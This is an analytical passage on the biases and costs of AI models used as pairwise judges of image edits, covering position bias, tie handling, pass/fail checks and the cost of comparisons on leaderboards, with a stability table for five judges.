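Pairwise judges can favour an edit because of its position. In their study of irrelevant cues, Huang and colleagues had judges compare two edits made for the same request, then swapped the display order. The swap reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5-Plus's verdicts, while repeating the identical query reversed 10.5%, so noise explains only a small part of the reversals.

Qwen3.5-Plus was by far the least stable of the five main judges. The table shows how often each judge gave the same verdict after the two edits swapped order. It also shows the share of pairs for which each judge named a winner and its accuracy on those pairs, first using one order and then counting a winner only if the judge picked the same edit in both orders.

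| Judge | Verdict survived | One order: decided | Accuracy | Both orders: decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90% | 84% | 88.5% | 77% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 93% | 84.5% | 81% | 89.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 98% | 87.8% | 79% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 94% | 72.6% | 64% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 35% | 98% | 49.9% | 31% | 36.7% |

The standard remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls and leaves more pairs undecided. For the first four judges, the verdicts this removed had been right only 52% to 66% of the time, so most were little better than guesses. The remedy mainly identifies guesses without correcting them, and none of the five judges becomes more accurate overall if undecided pairs get half credit.

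Qwen3.5-Plus looked worse when only the verdicts that agreed in both orders were counted. It chose the edit that people preferred in only 36.7% of these pairs, which is too low to be chance with about 136 pairs, so a judge can evidently be consistent and still wrong. Huang and colleagues do not explain this result.

A sixth judge, Qwen3-VL 32B, reversed 45.5% of its verdicts when the two edits swapped positions and 1.2% when the same query was repeated. *GenArena* uses a compressed version of this model for its main leaderboard. Asking in both orders, as Li and colleagues do, prevents a preference for one position from favouring either editor, but the resulting ties shrink the Elo gaps. An editor that wins 80% of the decided comparisons leads by 241 points if there are no ties, but by only 118 if 45.5% of all comparisons are ties. Elo ratings can therefore be compressed too, although the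 order of the two editors stays the same.

A claim about what people prefer can also sway judges' comparisons. Huang and colleagues added a note to the prompt saying that 90% of human evaluators preferred one of the images. When that image was the one people had actually rejected, the judges' agreement with people fell by 19 to 29 percentage points.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) raises similar doubts about text judges. It added distracting features to answers, such as an assertive tone, and found that pairwise preferences flipped more often than absolute scores did. A judge that is sensitive to small differences may also be sensitive to irrelevant ones.

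### Whether to allow ties

A judge that is allowed to declare ties may declare too many. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL 8B this option on GenAI-Bench. Among pairs for which people had a clear favourite, it declared a tie in nearly 40% and picked the favourite in 54.9%. When it had to choose, it picked the favourite in 83.9%. If its other verdicts stayed the same, it must have been right on about three-quarters of the pairs it had called ties, so it had useful information about them.

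A forced choice is a problem when two edits are equally good, because the judge has to pick a winner anyway. The judge recognised 65% of the pairs that people considered tied when it had a tie option, but without that option it must name a winner for all of them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that in text judging, two small GPT models gave the answers nearly equal scores on average but still picked winners when they had to compare them, and those winners often changed when the researchers repeated the query. *Think Before You Score* (2026) defends pointwise ties because two images can reasonably get the same score when they differ by less than one step on the scale.

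### When every edit is bad

Comparing two edits shows which is better, but not whether either is usable. In *EditAgent*'s benchmark, the retouchers found no usable candidate in 81 of the 600 sets (13.5%). A judge that only compares would have chosen a winner in all 81. The people who labelled pairs for Jiang and colleagues could answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad", but the prompt for the model judge has only "Tie" for both cases.

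Xu and colleagues add a pass-or-fail check. Their judge sees all candidates in one call and gives each a verdict, a score from 1 to 10 and a place in a ranking. The system accepts the top candidate only if it passes. Otherwise, it uses the judge's notes to try again, up to twice.

The check adds hardly any calls to the judge, but it brings back the absolute judgment that comparing was meant to avoid, along with the errors of any pass mark. The published accuracy figures leave out the 81 sets without a usable candidate, so they don't show how often the judge correctly rejects every candidate. Developers would need to measure that on edits that people have labeled usable or unusable.

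Comparisons are also expensive on a large leaderboard. Comparing all 16 editors with one another on all 1,200 test cases in *GEditBench v2* would take 144,000 comparisons for each criterion, or 288,000 in both orders. Scoring the same edits would take 19,200 calls. Adding a seventeenth editor would take another 19,200 comparisons in one order, but only 1,200 scores. Comparing a random sample of pairs can save money, but it widens the confidence intervals around the ratings.
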